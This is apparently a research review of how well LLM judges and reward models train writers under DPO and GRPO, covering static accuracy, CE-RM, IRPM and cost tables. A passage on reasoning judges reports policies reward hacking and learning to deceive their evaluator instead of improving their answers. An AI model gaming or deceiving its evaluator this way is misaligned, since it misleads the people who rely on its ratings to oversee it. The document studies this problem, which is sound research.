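The researchers also trained writers with copies of the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge saved at different points in its training. The copy from step 250 trained a better writer than the copy from step 300, even though its static accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%). The size of the difference is uncertain because the surviving evidence is a graph with smoothed curves. Still, a developer who keeps only the most accurate copy may discard one that would train a better writer.

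### Why accuracy and training value can part

The static test used stories by people, while in training the judge compared stories by a model that was changing in response to its verdicts. A judge that picks the better story in 83% of Reddit pairs may do much worse on two stories with the same opening line. Raychev and colleagues could not measure whether this happened, because their records did not reliably link the judges' verdicts on individual pairs to Gold's verdicts on the same pairs.

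Drift away from the starting model was not harmful in itself. In DPO, $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the writer close to its frozen copy. With an answer-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 let the writer change more and raised its peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100.

It also matters which pairs the judge gets wrong. For a pair of stories, let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the story Gold prefers relative to the other. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge agrees with Gold and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it disagrees. The difference between the two gradients is

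$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla\ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The effect of a mistake therefore depends on the pair. Suppose two judges both have a static accuracy of 80%. The first judge's mistakes are scattered, so they push the writer in different directions and partly cancel out. The second always picks the story with a sentimental ending, so its mistakes all push the writer the same way, and it will probably train a worse writer.

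Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same gap with reward models that output numbers. They trained ten such models on data with different shares of labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the true measure of quality. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several responses, but only 0.61 when it was used to train a policy with PPO. In the PPO experiments, the most informative test pairs had a high-ranking response as the winner and a middling one as the loser. As a policy improves, the reward model increasingly has to distinguish between good responses.

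*RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted how well a reward model chose the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model belonged to the same model family. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models throughout, so a mismatch between families can't explain their result.

### Mistakes that help and scores that barely differ

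Some mistakes can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy for a single prompt. In the simplest case, each response's logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score.

Suppose the piano story deserves a score of 1 and has a probability of 1%, the locksmith story deserves 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and the remaining 89% goes to dull stories that deserve −1. The average score is −0.80, so the locksmith story's logit grows at 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 and the piano story's at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. The policy therefore moves towards the locksmith story, the second best, and can stay there for a long time.

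If the judge mistakenly gives the locksmith story −1, the average falls to −0.98. The piano story's logit then grows at about 0.020, while the locksmith story's logit shrinks slightly. The mistake helps the policy reach the best story sooner, but on an open-ended task it also suppresses an acceptable one.

Shang and colleagues used this theory to adjust static accuracy. Their measure does not penalize a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse responses below the policy's current average, because training is unlikely to make such responses more common. They compared 13 reward models, using each to train four language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains from training better than static accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

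A judge can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 for the three lost-key stories could be in the right order and still provide little signal. The same reward model might separate another policy's responses clearly, so the best reward model depends on the policy. This problem doesn't apply directly to the story experiment, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice, not the size of the score gap.

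### Whether reasoning was to blame

In the story experiment, the answer-only judges learned by imitation and the thinking judges by reinforcement learning. Either the reasoning or the training method could have caused the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training writers.

Gold may also have favoured the answer-only judges. It was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, and every judge learned from its labels. Raychev and colleagues suggest that trained judges might revert to their original model's preferences on unfamiliar stories. If Gold and the answer-only judges did this in the same way, those judges would agree with Gold more often without being better at judging fiction.

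As a check, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared stories each writer produced at its peak. It preferred the writer trained with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. It preferred that writer in 17 of 40 comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter judges. The check is therefore inconclusive, and no human readers compared the trained writers.

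*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found the opposite ranking on general instructions. Its evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before scoring. Judges that scored responses without reasoning led to severe reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With reasoning judges, the policies' scores from the evaluator kept rising.

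Here too, static accuracy was a poor predictor of how highly the trained policy would be rated. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with the evaluator, where 100 is perfect, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, but the reasoning judge trained the more highly rated policy. That policy got its ratings by learning to deceive the evaluator rather than by giving better answers.

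The two experiments may be compatible. The successful reasoning judges had first imitated the evaluator's reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the judges led to the same reward hacking as judges without reasoning. In both experiments, the more successful judges also matched the evaluator in whether they reasoned before answering. They may have learned the evaluator's blind spots along with its standards. Human ratings of the policies from both experiments would help settle this.

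### CE-RM and the case against pairwise judging

Hu, He and colleagues (*CE-RM*, 2026) blame the gap between judges' benchmark performance and their usefulness in training partly on pairwise judging. Most generative reward models learn to choose between two responses, and most benchmarks test them on that task. But GRPO needs a score for every response in a group, and comparing every pair to produce those scores takes a lot of compute. They also think developers have paid too little attention to the criteria judges use.

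Their judge, CE-RM-4B, writes criteria after reading only the prompt. It then scores each response separately against those same criteria, from 0 to 10 in half points. A judge that writes its criteria after reading each response might reward the piano story for emotion and the crow story for humour, which would make the two scores hard to compare.

In a preliminary test with Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 79.8% with direct scoring to 83.0% with shared criteria. On RewardBench, it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger gain on RM-Bench to its six responses per prompt; RewardBench has two. But RewardBench also left less room for improvement.

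The judge trained on about 5,700 pairs of responses with a recorded preference. For each prompt, it wrote four sets of criteria, then scored both responses twice under each set. The reward for each set was the share of score comparisons in which the preferred response scored higher. If the preferred response scored 8 and 7 and the other scored 7 and 6, three of the four comparisons would be correct and one would be tied, for a reward of 0.75.

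Hu and colleagues then used several judges to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. These are its scores on version 2 of Arena-Hard, with eight responses per group:

| Judge used in training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32 billion parameters | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Version of CE-RM without shared criteria | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 18.2 | 49.1 |

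The results support using shared criteria, which added about nine points in creative writing. The experiment doesn't test the complaint about pairwise judging, because every judge in the table scored responses one at a time.

Other evidence suggests that this complaint doesn't explain the gap. Hu and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues for the gap, but the reward models in that work already scored each response separately. In the story experiment, both kinds of judge were pairwise, and online DPO used their choices without converting them into scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* found the same pattern with pointwise and pairwise judges. Pairwise judging may be inconvenient for GRPO, but switching to pointwise scores won't make static accuracy a reliable guide to training.

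### IRPM and the cost of comparisons

Training a pointwise judge normally requires people to score individual responses, which costs more than asking them which of two is better. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training the judge on ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. In the version they chose, a score for the preferred response earns 1 if it is above the rejected response's average and −1 otherwise, and the rule is reversed for the rejected response.

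Suppose the preferred story gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the rejected story gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. The averages are 6.75 and 6. The preferred story's 5 is below the rejected story's average, and the rejected story's 7 is above the preferred story's average, so those two critiques earn −1 and the other six earn 1. For pairs that annotators marked "much better", a score has to be on the correct side of the other story's average by a full point.

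In a version that also rewarded larger gaps between scores, the judge kept widening the gaps until training collapsed. *Writing-Zero* also rewards its judge for larger gaps, but only up to two points.

The 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge averaged 77.2% on four benchmarks, while the best pairwise judge tested averaged 81.8%. Averaging eight scores for each response raised IRPM's result to 81.3%. Part of the gain came from a drop in ties, from 8.2% of comparisons to 0.5%.

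The main advantage of pointwise judging is its cost. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 judgements, which the conference summary of *IRPM* rounds to "nearly 5,000". Averaging several scores reduces the saving:

| Method | Judgements for 8 responses | Judgements for 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 8 | 100 |
| Average of eight scores per response | 64 | 800 |
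| Every pair, one order | 28 | 4,950 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 9,900 |

With a typical GRPO group of eight answers, averaging eight scores per answer takes more judgements than comparing every pair in both orders. Scoring answers individually saves many judgements only when groups are larger or each answer is scored once. Pairwise methods also don't need to compare every pair. *Writing-Zero* compares the answers in each group with one answer from that group, and online DPO needs only one pair per prompt.

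Song and colleagues compared IRPM with RRM as judges for training. For each group of eight responses, IRPM gave eight scores, while RRM, a pairwise judge, made 32 comparisons. The policy trained with IRPM did better on parts of MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. MMLU-Pro questions have checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that IRPM would train better story writers. In the earlier *MatrixReward* and *RankBuffer* experiments on open-ended tasks, comparing responses with each other worked better than scoring them separately.

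IRPM's scores also can't show on their own whether a response is acceptable. Like Bradley–Terry scores, they have no fixed zero point, because training only compares scores for responses to the same prompt.
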